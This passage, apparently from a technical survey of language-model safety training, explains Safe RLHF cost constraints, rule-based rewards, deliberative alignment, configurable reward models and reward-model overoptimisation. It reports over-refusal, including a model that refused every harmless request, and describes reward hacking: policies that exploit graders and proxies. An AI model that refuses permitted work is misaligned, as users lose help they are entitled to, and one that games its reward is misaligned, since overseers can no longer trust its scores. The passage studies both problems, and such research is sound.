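while λ itself keeps changing. It goes up when the average cost breaks the constraint and comes down when the constraint holds. The team compared this with seven fixed prices between 0.01 and 100. The extreme prices improved one aim at the other's expense, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, still gave smaller improvements than the adjustable price.

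Safe RLHF constrains the average cost rather than the cost of every answer, so a policy can pass while still giving harmful answers. Suppose 90% of a policy's answers have a cost of −2 and 10% have a cost of +10. The average cost is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8, so the policy passes with d at zero, although one answer in ten has a cost far above the limit. If the harmful answers are also the more helpful ones, training can raise the average reward by producing more of them, and the constraint won't bind until they make up one answer in six.

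A margin doesn't solve this problem. Setting d to 1 brings the total to 0.2, so the example policy fails. But it can pass again by making its harmless answers more harmless. If their cost falls from −2 to −3, the total falls to −0.7, even though the harmful 10% haven't changed.

### What Safe RLHF achieved

Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B. In each round, they collected new answers and labels and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round, they also searched for prompts that still elicited harmful answers. On the team's evaluation prompts, crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human judges and GPT-4 also rated the final model as more helpful. The averaging problem does not affect the 2.45% figure, because it is the share of individual answers that people labelled harmful.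 The figure does depend on the choice of prompts, which were all single-turn.

Separating the two questions also made the labelling more consistent. Crowdworkers agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they answered each question separately, but 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. In spot checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate annotations and fewer than 80% of the combined ones.

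Dai and colleagues trained a "unified" cost model on data from all three rounds to make evaluation quicker. It put 85.83% of test answers on the correct side of zero, and they used it to plot how the answers of successive models moved towards the safe side. They never trained a policy on it, which is a useful precaution. But its training data came from the same annotation effort as the data for the cost models used to train the policies, so it could share their errors, just as the two reward models that Anthropic trained on halves of one dataset could share each other's.

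An accuracy of 85.83% is also too low to measure a harm rate of 2.45%. If the unified model made errors at the same rate on harmful and harmless answers from the final policy, it would flag about 21 of the 24 or 25 harmful answers in every 1,000, plus about 138 harmless ones. The measured harm rate would then be 16%. The real errors may well be distributed differently, but we can't tell from a single accuracy figure. Cost scores can therefore show that one model is much safer than another even when they are too inaccurate to show that a model is safe enough.

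### Counting the harmful answers separately

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) named the averaging problem "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, and found it in practice as well as in theory. A Safe RLHF model they tested had an average cost of −12.50, far below the line, but more than 9% of its answers had a cost above zero.

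To fix this, they replace each cost with max(C, 0) before averaging, so very safe answers count as zero and can't offset harmful ones. In the example policy, the average becomes 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, and it reaches zero only when no answer is above the line. During training, the policy is rewarded only for helpfulness on answers at or below the line, while answers above it also carry a penalty. The weight on the penalty never falls, although the team capped it to keep training under control. Starting from Alpaca-7B, this method raised the share of answers with a cost at or below zero to 96.08%, compared with 90.58% for Safe RLHF. Peng and colleagues used the same cost model for training and for this evaluation.

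*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. At every cost level, the share of the new policy's answers above that level must not exceed the reference model's share. The method can also put extra weight on the worst answers. It produced more harmless answers than Safe RLHF while remaining competitive on helpfulness. The standard is relative, however, so if a tenth of the reference model's answers have a cost of +10, a tenth of the new policy's answers may too.

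### High-confidence tests of the average

A measured average can also fall below the line by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, dealt with this by setting some prompts aside for a final test. After training, the developer generates answers to these prompts, scores them and calculates an upper confidence bound:

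upper bound = average cost + t · (standard deviation of the costs) / √m

Here m is the number of test answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is below the threshold, the method returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The developer chooses δ in advance, and the probability that the method returns a model whose true average cost is over the threshold is at most δ.

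In the example policy, the costs have a standard deviation of 3.6. With 30 test answers and δ at 0.1, the upper bound on the average cost is about +0.06 and the policy fails. With 1,000 test answers, the bound is about −0.65 and the policy passes. The larger test estimates the average more precisely, but a tenth of the policy's answers are still harmful.

Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the safety labels, so its zero is arbitrary and may not match what people call safe. The guarantee about that cost is still mathematically valid, but it assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as in the test. The team notes that adversaries who rephrase their requests would weaken it. In 30 trials with δ at 0.1, the method never returned a model over the threshold. That fits the guarantee, though with so few trials the true failure rate could still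 be as high as about 9.5%.

### A cost model trained only on labels

Pandit and colleagues dropped the comparisons instead. They trained a classifier on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe, and used its estimate of the probability of harm, between 0 and 1, as the cost. They also replaced the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty weight λ, which applies only when the average cost exceeds a threshold c₀. The policy maximises

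average R − λ · max( average C − c₀, 0 )

This formula looks very similar to that of Peng and colleagues, but it takes the average before the maximum, so safe answers can again offset harmful ones. If 90% of answers have a cost of 0.05 and 10% have a cost of 0.95, the average is 0.14, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the penalty is zero. Pandit and colleagues state that their method enforces safety on average, not for each answer.

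They prove that the best possible policy exceeds the threshold by at most ε if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward. This assumes that the best compliant policy has a non-negative average reward; otherwise, λ must be twice as large. If rewards go up to 10 and the developer tolerates an excess of 0.1, λ must be at least 100. In practice, the team used a moderate λ because even a value of 30 made the model noticeably less helpful.

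To separate the effects of the new cost model and the new penalty, the team trained policies with each combination and had people judge the answers. With the cost model and penalty from Safe RLHF, 64.0% of answers were safe. Replacing only the penalty raised this to 70.3%, replacing only the cost model raised it to 75.3%, and replacing both raised it to 93.6%. The prompts came from the team's own evaluation set, so another set might show smaller gains. Dai and colleagues found in 2023 that a plain safety classifier was much less effective than their cost model at reducing harm. The data may explain the difference, since Pandit and colleagues deliberately included safe answers that contain alarming words.

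### Applying the price when choosing answers

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies the Safe RLHF multiplier, λ, to best-of-n sampling. The user gets the sampled answer with the highest value of R − λC. To set λ, the team samples answers to a small set of calibration prompts and searches for a λ at which the estimated average cost meets the developer's budget. The search is easy because the average cost never rises as λ increases.

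The team arrived at a λ of 0.6 for one of its models. An answer with reward 5 and cost 4 then scores 2.6, lower than the 4.2 for an answer with reward 3 and cost −2. But an answer with reward 10 and cost 5 scores 7, higher than the 4 for a harmless answer with reward 1 and cost −5. The method can therefore return an answer over the line even when a safe one is available.

Pandit and colleagues avoid this in their version of best-of-n by penalising only the part of each answer's cost that is above the threshold. If at least one sampled answer has a cost below the threshold and λ is large enough, the chosen answer's cost exceeds the threshold by at most ε. This guarantee applies to a single answer, but it depends on the cost model scoring that answer correctly, and choosing among many samples favours answers whose harm the cost model underestimates.

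### Guarantees about a learned cost

All of these guarantees concern C, a number that a network produces, so none of them bounds the harm people would find in the answers.

| Method | What it guarantees about the learned cost | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues | Nothing for a given trained model; training aims for an average of at most −d | – |
| Rectified optimisation, Peng and colleagues | No answer has a cost above zero | An exact solution exists and training finds it |
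| High-confidence test, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues | The average is within the threshold, except with probability δ | The mix of prompts stays the same; the sample average is roughly normally distributed |
| Certifiable Safe RLHF, Pandit and colleagues | The average exceeds the threshold by at most ε | Training finds the best policy; λ is large enough |
| Lagrangian reward augmentation, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues | The estimated λ is close to the one that meets the average-cost budget | Enough calibration prompts and samples; applies to scoring whole answers, not single words |

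Other judges often disagree with the learned cost. Peng and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge the models, and it rated only 51.16% of the Safe RLHF model's answers safe, while the cost model rated 90.58% safe. Part of the gap comes from the two evaluations using different prompts, since Alpaca-7B, before any safety training, also scored lower with GPT-4 (23.74%) than with the cost model (43.99%). But the two judges also ranked the methods differently. The cost model put Safe RLHF ahead of SACPO, a method that trains directly on preference data, by 90.58% to 80.72%, while GPT-4 put SACPO ahead by 59.50% to 51.16%. This could be because Safe RLHF partly learned to score well with its cost model without becoming safer, but the different prompts could also explain it.

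In tests by Pandit and colleagues, Safe RLHF's cost model was much too strict. It passed only 94 of 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF policy, although human experts confirmed at least 714 of the 1,000 as safe. It flagged an answer that told a novelist nobody can realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The team attributes this to the model's sensitivity to alarming words. Their own cost model passed 786 of the answers, 72 of which the experts judged unsafe. With the pass line at zero, the proportions of safe and unsafe answers that passed evidently varied greatly with the prompts.

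The evaluation of Lagrangian reward augmentation raises the same problem. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues trained their reward and cost models on BeaverTails, then graded the results with Peking University's unified models, which they treated as a gold standard. The answers scored as very harmful when λ was zero and much safer at the calibrated λ. When GPT-4o-mini graded the same best-of-n answers, changing λ made almost no difference to the scores.

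The team argues that the GPT judge is at fault because it merges helpfulness and harmlessness into one impression of quality. Its ratings for the two correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the unified models. That explanation is plausible, but it is also plausible that λ mostly changes features that cost models trained on similar annotations have learned to associate with harm. Human safety labels on a sample of the chosen answers, like those behind the 2.45% that Dai and colleagues reported, would help distinguish these explanations.

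## OpenAI's rule-based rewards

The cost models from Peking University give each answer a single harm score, which doesn't show which rule a flagged answer broke. In 2022, DeepMind instead wrote out the rules and checked each one separately for Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. OpenAI then built a version of this method in which a language model does most of the checking.

### Sparrow's rule model

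*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a chatbot given 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". Each rater saw one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and recorded whether it did. The team trained a rule model on these records. The model takes a conversation and the text of one rule and returns the probability that the chatbot broke that rule. A single network can handle every rule because the rule is part of its input.

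Specific rules gave more consistent labels than a general ban on harmful statements. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between two raters on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule was 0.53, compared with 0.37 for the general ban. The rule model also did better than a classifier trained on the same data with one overall safe-or-unsafe label. Given one conversation with a violation and one without, the rule model ranked them correctly 85% of the time and the classifier 77%, though the test set had only about 160 conversations.

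However, a list of rules does not cover every harm. In at least 19 of 566 conversations where raters tried to provoke harm of any kind, they found harms that none of the specific rules covered. When raters tried to make the final version of Sparrow break a particular rule, it did so in 8% of conversations, but training did not help with several rules, including those on stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The team had collected less data for these rules out of concern for the raters' well-being.

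### From a written policy to a reward

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe OpenAI's method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. They wanted to avoid the errors that arise when people turn instructions into preference data. In one experiment, some annotators favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help people in other countries. They also wanted more detailed rules than Constitutional AI's general principles, which left the model to determine what counted as harmful.

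OpenAI's method starts from a behaviour policy, which matches each kind of request to a type of answer. A request for malware calls for a hard refusal, in which the model briefly apologises and says it can't help. A request for methods of self-harm calls for a soft refusal, in which the model acknowledges the user's distress but still declines. If the user only wants a hateful text classified, the model should comply.

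The team then broke the policy into 21 propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". For each proposition, a grader (a language model trained only to be helpful) reads the request, the answer and a few worked examples, then replies "yes" or "no". The probability it gives to "yes" is the proposition's score. The team also combined these scores into probabilities for five overall classes, from "ideal" to "disallowed".

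The reward for an answer y to a prompt x is a weighted sum of these numbers plus the score H from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness:

total(x, y) = H(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + … + w_N φ_N(x, y)

Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities, each w is its weight, and N is between 18 and 23, depending on the type of answer required.

To find the weights, the team had a language model write four answers of varying quality to each of about 6,700 prompts. The behaviour policy determines how these answers should rank, so nobody has to label them. For every pair in which a should rank above b, the loss is

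loss = max( 0, 1 + total(x, b) − total(x, a) )

This loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher. There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in InstructGPT, with the total score as the reward.

### A correct but judgemental refusal

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, and the policy produces three answers. The first apologises briefly and declines, the second does the same but adds that the request is reprehensible, and the third gives instructions. A simplified scoring rule might use four propositions with made-up weights: +0.5 for an apology, +1 for refusing, −1.5 for judgemental language and −3 for disallowed content.

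| Answer | Apology | Refuses | Judgemental | Disallowed | Rule score | Helpfulness score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.42 | 1.00 | 2.42 |
| Judgemental refusal | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| Instructions | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | −2.94 | 1.10 | −1.84 |

The helpfulness scores are close together because Mu and colleagues found that their helpfulness model hardly separated good refusals, bad refusals and disallowed content. The judgemental refusal would rank first on helpfulness alone. The rules put the plain refusal 1.21 points ahead of it, and a developer can see that nearly all of the difference comes from one proposition.

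The result depends on the grader, though. If the grader had given the judgemental refusal only a 10% probability of being judgemental, that answer's total would have been 2.49 and training would have favoured it.

### The comparison with human feedback

Mu and colleagues compared three models. The first learned only from helpfulness data. The second also learned from safety comparisons by annotators who knew the policies well and rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. The third used helpfulness data and rule-based rewards. Researchers on the team then judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

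| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages. The rule-based model scored higher than the human-data model because it refused 3% of harmless requests, while the human-data model refused 15%. For example, the human-data model refused a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

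But F1 penalizes needless refusals and unsafe answers equally. The model with no safety data has a higher F1 than the one trained on human safety data, even though more than 6% of the former's answers were unsafe. The rule-based model's 2.7% unsafe rate is a share of all its answers, most of which were to harmless requests. If all its unsafe answers were to requests it should have refused, it answered about one in seven of those requests unsafely.

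A larger test suggests a lower rate of unsafe answers. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, Meta's Llama Guard classifier labeled about 5% of the rule-based model's answers unsafe, compared with about 1% for the human-data model. The rules greatly reduced over-refusal but also reduced safety to some extent.

Before this comparison, OpenAI had to fix the human-data model, whose first version scored perfectly on safety but refused every harmless request in the evaluation. Only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts had included a refusal marked as bad, so the reward model scored refusals almost as highly as helpful answers. This imbalance caused the excessive refusals even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. OpenAI corrected it by adding about 50 different stock refusals as bad examples.

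### What a developer can inspect

With rule-based rewards, a developer can trace a low score to a proposition and check the grader's verdict against the answer. Changing a rule is also quicker than collecting new comparisons. OpenAI's July 2024 post *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* lists this speed as an advantage and says that the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4. The rules can also correct an existing reward model. When Mu and colleagues added them to the reward model trained on human safety data, over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points.

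The grader's verdicts can be wrong. The team tested graders of four sizes on 518 answers that researchers had labelled. The smallest was right 44% of the time on average, which is worse than chance, and the largest 94%. The largest grader's accuracy also varied between propositions. It was right 97% of the time on disallowed content and 91% on judgemental language, but only 83% on whether an answer fully complied with the request. The team had used the same answers to adjust the grader's instructions, so accuracy on new ones could well be lower.

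A policy can also learn to exploit a grader's mistakes. In *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe learned judges of open-ended answers as noisy and gameable, whereas a program can check answers in formats such as multiple choice. In training, they pair open-ended prompts with checkable versions and use performance on the checkable version as a reference for the open-ended one. OpenAI also warns in its post that moving safety checks from people to AI can reduce human oversight and amplify the grader's biases.

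For their automatic safety tests, Mu and colleagues used a cut-off for each proposition instead of the weighted total. They chose the cut-offs using the hand-labelled answers, then counted the answers that contained disallowed content or wrongly refused. These counts are much closer to a measure of compliance than the reward is, because each refers to a written rule and uses a cut-off whose error rates people can measure. However, the same grader supplied both the training signal and the test verdicts, so the team added the human evaluation as a check.

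### Weighting several rules

A policy is trained on a single number, so its developers have to decide how much each rule counts. Sparrow's training reward used the plain average of the rule scores. An answer that certainly follows 22 of the 23 rules and has a 1% chance of following the last still averages 0.96. Glaese and colleagues rescaled the rule scores by their usual spread before adding the preference score, so a small drop could still matter. To choose among sampled answers, they instead used the geometric mean, which is 0.82 in this example and zero if the answer certainly breaks any rule.

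OpenAI's weighted sum has no such floor. In the bomb example, the instructions would get a higher total reward than the plain refusal if the helpfulness model scored them above 5.36. The fitted weights give unsafe answers lower totals on the examples used for fitting, but reinforcement learning may find answers with much higher helpfulness scores than those examples have.

Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand, evenly spaced from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content. These weights generally led to more over-refusal than the fitted ones. Multiplying them by ten made the model about as safe as the human-data model, with less over-refusal. The written policy was the same each time, so the policy alone doesn't determine the balance between safety and over-refusal.

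Li, Chen and colleagues propose in *ENCORE* (2026) that the rules' weights be set from the ratings themselves. They had a language model rate the answers in about 70,000 pairs from Anthropic's and Peking University's preference data against ten safety rules. For each rule they calculated the entropy of the ratings, which is zero if every answer gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. Rules with higher entropy tended to be worse at predicting which answer people had preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on Anthropic's data and −0.96 on Peking University's.

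ENCORE therefore gives rule k, with entropy H_k, a weight proportional to e^(−H_k/2). A rule whose entropy is 1 higher than another's gets about 61% of the other's weight. On the safety questions of RewardBench, a public test of reward models, these weights raised accuracy to 88.5%, from 85.5% with equal weights. But on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the model scored the helpful answer above a refusal only 72% of the time.

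The formula doesn't measure a rule's importance. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and so gets the largest possible weight, even though it can't distinguish any two answers. Li and colleagues' proof in support of their method assumes that the high-entropy rule does not rate preferred answers higher, which doesn't follow from its ratings being evenly spread. Failure to predict preferences is also a poor reason to discount a rule that a safety standard requires. A privacy rule might have widely spread ratings because answers differ in how much they reveal.

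### Deliberative alignment and safe-completions

With rule-based rewards, the grader is given the policy but the model being trained is not. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the text of the safety specifications and trains it to reason about them before answering. The developers first give a reasoning model a prompt with the relevant specification and record its reasoning and answer. They then train on the same prompt without the specification, so that the model has to recall the rules. In the reinforcement-learning stage, according to BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, a judge model scores each answer against the specification and the score serves as the reward. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models. The Decoder reported that in OpenAI's tests, o1 did notably better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at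 rejecting harmful requests while allowing acceptable ones.

Training of this kind still depended heavily on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, asked o3 for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics in two different wordings. It answered one in full and refused the other. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed the reward to judge what the answer contains:

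reward = h · s

The reward is h × s, where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the policy, both from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy has s = 0, so its reward is zero however helpful it is. A refusal that explains itself and offers a safe alternative can get a good h, which encourages the model to give more than a bare "no". But an answer with a minor violation can still get a higher reward than a fully compliant one if it is more helpful. For example, an answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 gets 0.63, while a fully compliant answer with h = 0.6 gets 0.60.

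The team trained two otherwise similar models, one with the new reward and one with refusal training. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new-reward model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They judged the new-reward model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. The new-reward model did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, though Yuan and colleagues say these additional failures were probably less severe.

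According to Yuan and colleagues, Anthropic's February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet describes a similar preference for more helpful answers that comply with policy. *ALTSTEER* (2026) notes that research on safety training is also moving away from bare refusals and towards explanations and safer alternatives.

Teaching a model safety rules can also make it refuse too often. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, tested an open model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training on STAR-1, a public dataset of reasoning about safety rules. Safe answers rose from 69% to 91%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 5% to 19%. Their method instead lets the model look up rules when it needs them and rewards it with a hand-set formula. A safe answer to a harmful request earns 1.5 points. On a harmless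 request that sounds risky, a safe answer earns 0.5 points and helping earns another 1.0. The model loses points for faults such as inventing a rule. With this method, the model gave 99% safe answers and refused 4% of harmless requests, but the same safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, supplied both the safety reward and the test verdicts.

### Reward models that read the policy

*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) extends Sparrow's idea of making the rule part of the input. Its reward model reads a whole safety policy along with the conversation and returns a safety score between 0 and 1. A developer can change the policy without retraining the reward model. To teach the model to follow the policy it is given, the team kept real conversations and varied the rules, for example by adding a category that made a previously safe answer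 unsafe. They also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same rule, and trained the model to score an answer as safer under the lenient one.

The model reached an F1 of 94.6% on CoSApien, which tests policies it had not trained on, compared with 86.9% for the next-best model. F1 here combines precision and recall on unsafe answers, so it isn't comparable with the 97.1 for rule-based rewards. On DynaBench, which has longer and more intricate policies, the model reached 75.8%. Its scores on CoSApien were also closer to true probabilities than the other models' scores, which would make it easier to set a pass line with a known meaning.

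The model didn't rely on the written policy alone, though. Jiang and colleagues tested it on answers that each broke a single rule. It flagged 84% of them when the policy included that rule, and about 72% when the rule was deleted. The figure dropped to about 14% only when they replaced the rule with explicit permission. A developer who removes a rule from the policy therefore can't assume that the rule no longer affects the score.

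Jiang and colleagues also trained models on the safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score. Under rules written for an Arab publisher, one of these models scored 0.77 for safety and 4.75 for helpfulness, compared with 0.92 and 3.80 when an ordinary Llama model supplied the safety score. The team considers the first result the better balance, and it scores higher on their combined measure, but a customer with a minimum safety requirement might disagree. They did not test for reward hacking, and they acknowledge that a configurable reward leaves room for answers that satisfy a request without literally breaking the rules.

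## The overoptimisation experiment of 2022

Checking a reward score against human judgements is expensive because it takes so many of them. In October 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people. Their paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimisation, which means optimising a proxy so far that its score keeps rising while what it stands for falls. Researchers were still using the paper's set-up and formulas in 2026.

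### A reward model in place of people

The large model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues called it the gold reward model and treated its score as the truth. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the answer that the gold model scored higher counted as the preferred one. This gave the team 100,000 comparisons. They set aside 10% for testing and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

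The team then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n in some experiments and the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO in others, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero. They also rescaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

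They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, this depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats from the starting policy, and choosing the best of 60,000 gives about 10. A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. For PPO, the team set the KL penalty to zero in all but one experiment, so the reward did not penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point.

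### The two laws

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score R followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, a sets how fast the true score rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. This example for best-of-n uses a = 1 and b = 0.2. For simplicity, it also treats the proxy score as equal to d, because the proxies' scores eventually grew roughly in line with d.

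| d | n needed | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 147 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 24 million | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

The true score peaks at d = 2.5 and falls back to zero at d = 5, while the proxy score doubles. With these constants, losing the whole gain through best-of-n would take 200 billion samples per prompt, so nobody would do it in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each step starts from the policy the last step produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

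Reinforcement learning also needed more KL divergence than best-of-n to raise the true score, and more before overoptimisation lowered it. When the team plotted the true score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore not be safe for the other.

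Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes. They chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, because its slope there is infinite.

The team's explanation is that the proxy makes two kinds of error. The first is noise. If the noise is independent of the true score, both are normally distributed, and the noise has a third of the true score's variance, then each extra point of proxy score brings three quarters of a point of true score. Such noise slows the rise in true score but never makes it fall. The team attributes the fall mostly to the second kind of error, which occurs on answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy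 may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. The team had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

### Larger proxies and more data

When proxies of different sizes were trained on the same 90,000 comparisons, a and b changed smoothly with proxy size. In reinforcement learning, a stayed roughly constant and b was smaller for larger proxies, so the true score reached a higher peak at a larger d. In the best-of-n example, halving b to 0.1 raises the peak score from 1.25 to 2.5 and moves it from d = 2.5 to d = 5.

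More comparisons also helped, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons improved the true score substantially, while four passes over the same comparisons made no difference to it.

The team was surprised that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy any sooner. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher true score than the smaller one and gained less, but its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They tested only two policy sizes.

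The KL penalty did not change the true score at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

### A gold standard that was also a model

The experiment measures how far a small reward model departs from a large one. It doesn't measure any gap between the gold model's score and what people want, which the team names as the main limitation. The gold model was trained on InstructGPT's comparisons, in which contractors put helpfulness first. Any fluent but harmful answer that it scored highly counted as a success. The gold model and the proxies also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so they may have made some of the same mistakes. Overoptimisation, measured by real human judgement, could therefore be worse than the curves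 show.

The general pattern also appears in practice. In *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book, on over-optimisation, Lambert says that a typical RLHF run looks healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while other evaluations of the model peak and then decline.

Gao and colleagues also expected the laws might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, which theirs were not.

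### When a proxy cannot be hacked

A better proxy postpones the fall, but ruling it out is much harder. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They use the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the true reward is 1 point per room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. Adding the bedroom to the proxy makes it unhackable, because it then never reverses the true reward's ranking of two cleaning plans.

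A proxy can also rank outcomes wrongly by ignoring differences in importance. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 points, a proxy that counts each as 1 ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone (worth 3). Similarly, a safety score that only counts violations ranks an answer with one catastrophic violation above an answer with two trivial ones.

The robot has only eight possible plans, but when a policy can choose at random, almost no proxy is unhackable. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best policy and the worst. Another policy, P, is truly as good as following the best policy 70% of the time and the worst 30% of the time, but the proxy scores it like a 50–50 mixture. A 60–40 mixture then has a higher proxy score than P but is truly worse. To avoid this, the proxy must place every policy at the same point between worst and best as the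 true reward does, so it must rank all policies identically. The only exceptions are constant rewards. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result still holds among near-optimal policies.

Their proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. For a finite list of policies, they conclude that a useful unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' visit counts, which record how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. A language model's probabilities can vary continuously, so the result for finite lists is little help in RLHF.

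The theorem shows that some change to the policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward, but it doesn't show that training will make that change. Skalse and colleagues note that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Developers rely on the KL penalty to keep training away from such changes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail completely if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme score shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

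Their argument uses a policy that makes very high scores slightly more common. Suppose the average score is zero and the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for large t. A new policy produces scores above 1,000 with probability 1%, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score is at least 10 points higher, but it is only about 0.15 nats from the starting policy. If it instead produces scores above a million once in 100,000 answers, the gain is still at least 10 points and the distance drops to about 0.0003 nats. If scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, producing scores above 1,000 with probability 1% would move the policy about 5,000 nats from the starting policy.

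With a heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the starting policy. If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and true quality is light-tailed, these policies are no better than the starting one. The proof assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it normally does in RLHF, but doesn't require the errors to be independent of quality. It shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to move the policy far from its starting point than to find one of them.

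They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

They examined two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies. The scores were roughly normally distributed in most of their tests, although the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the starting policy but gain less than 0.03 points. They therefore found no sign of the catastrophic case in these models, though the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

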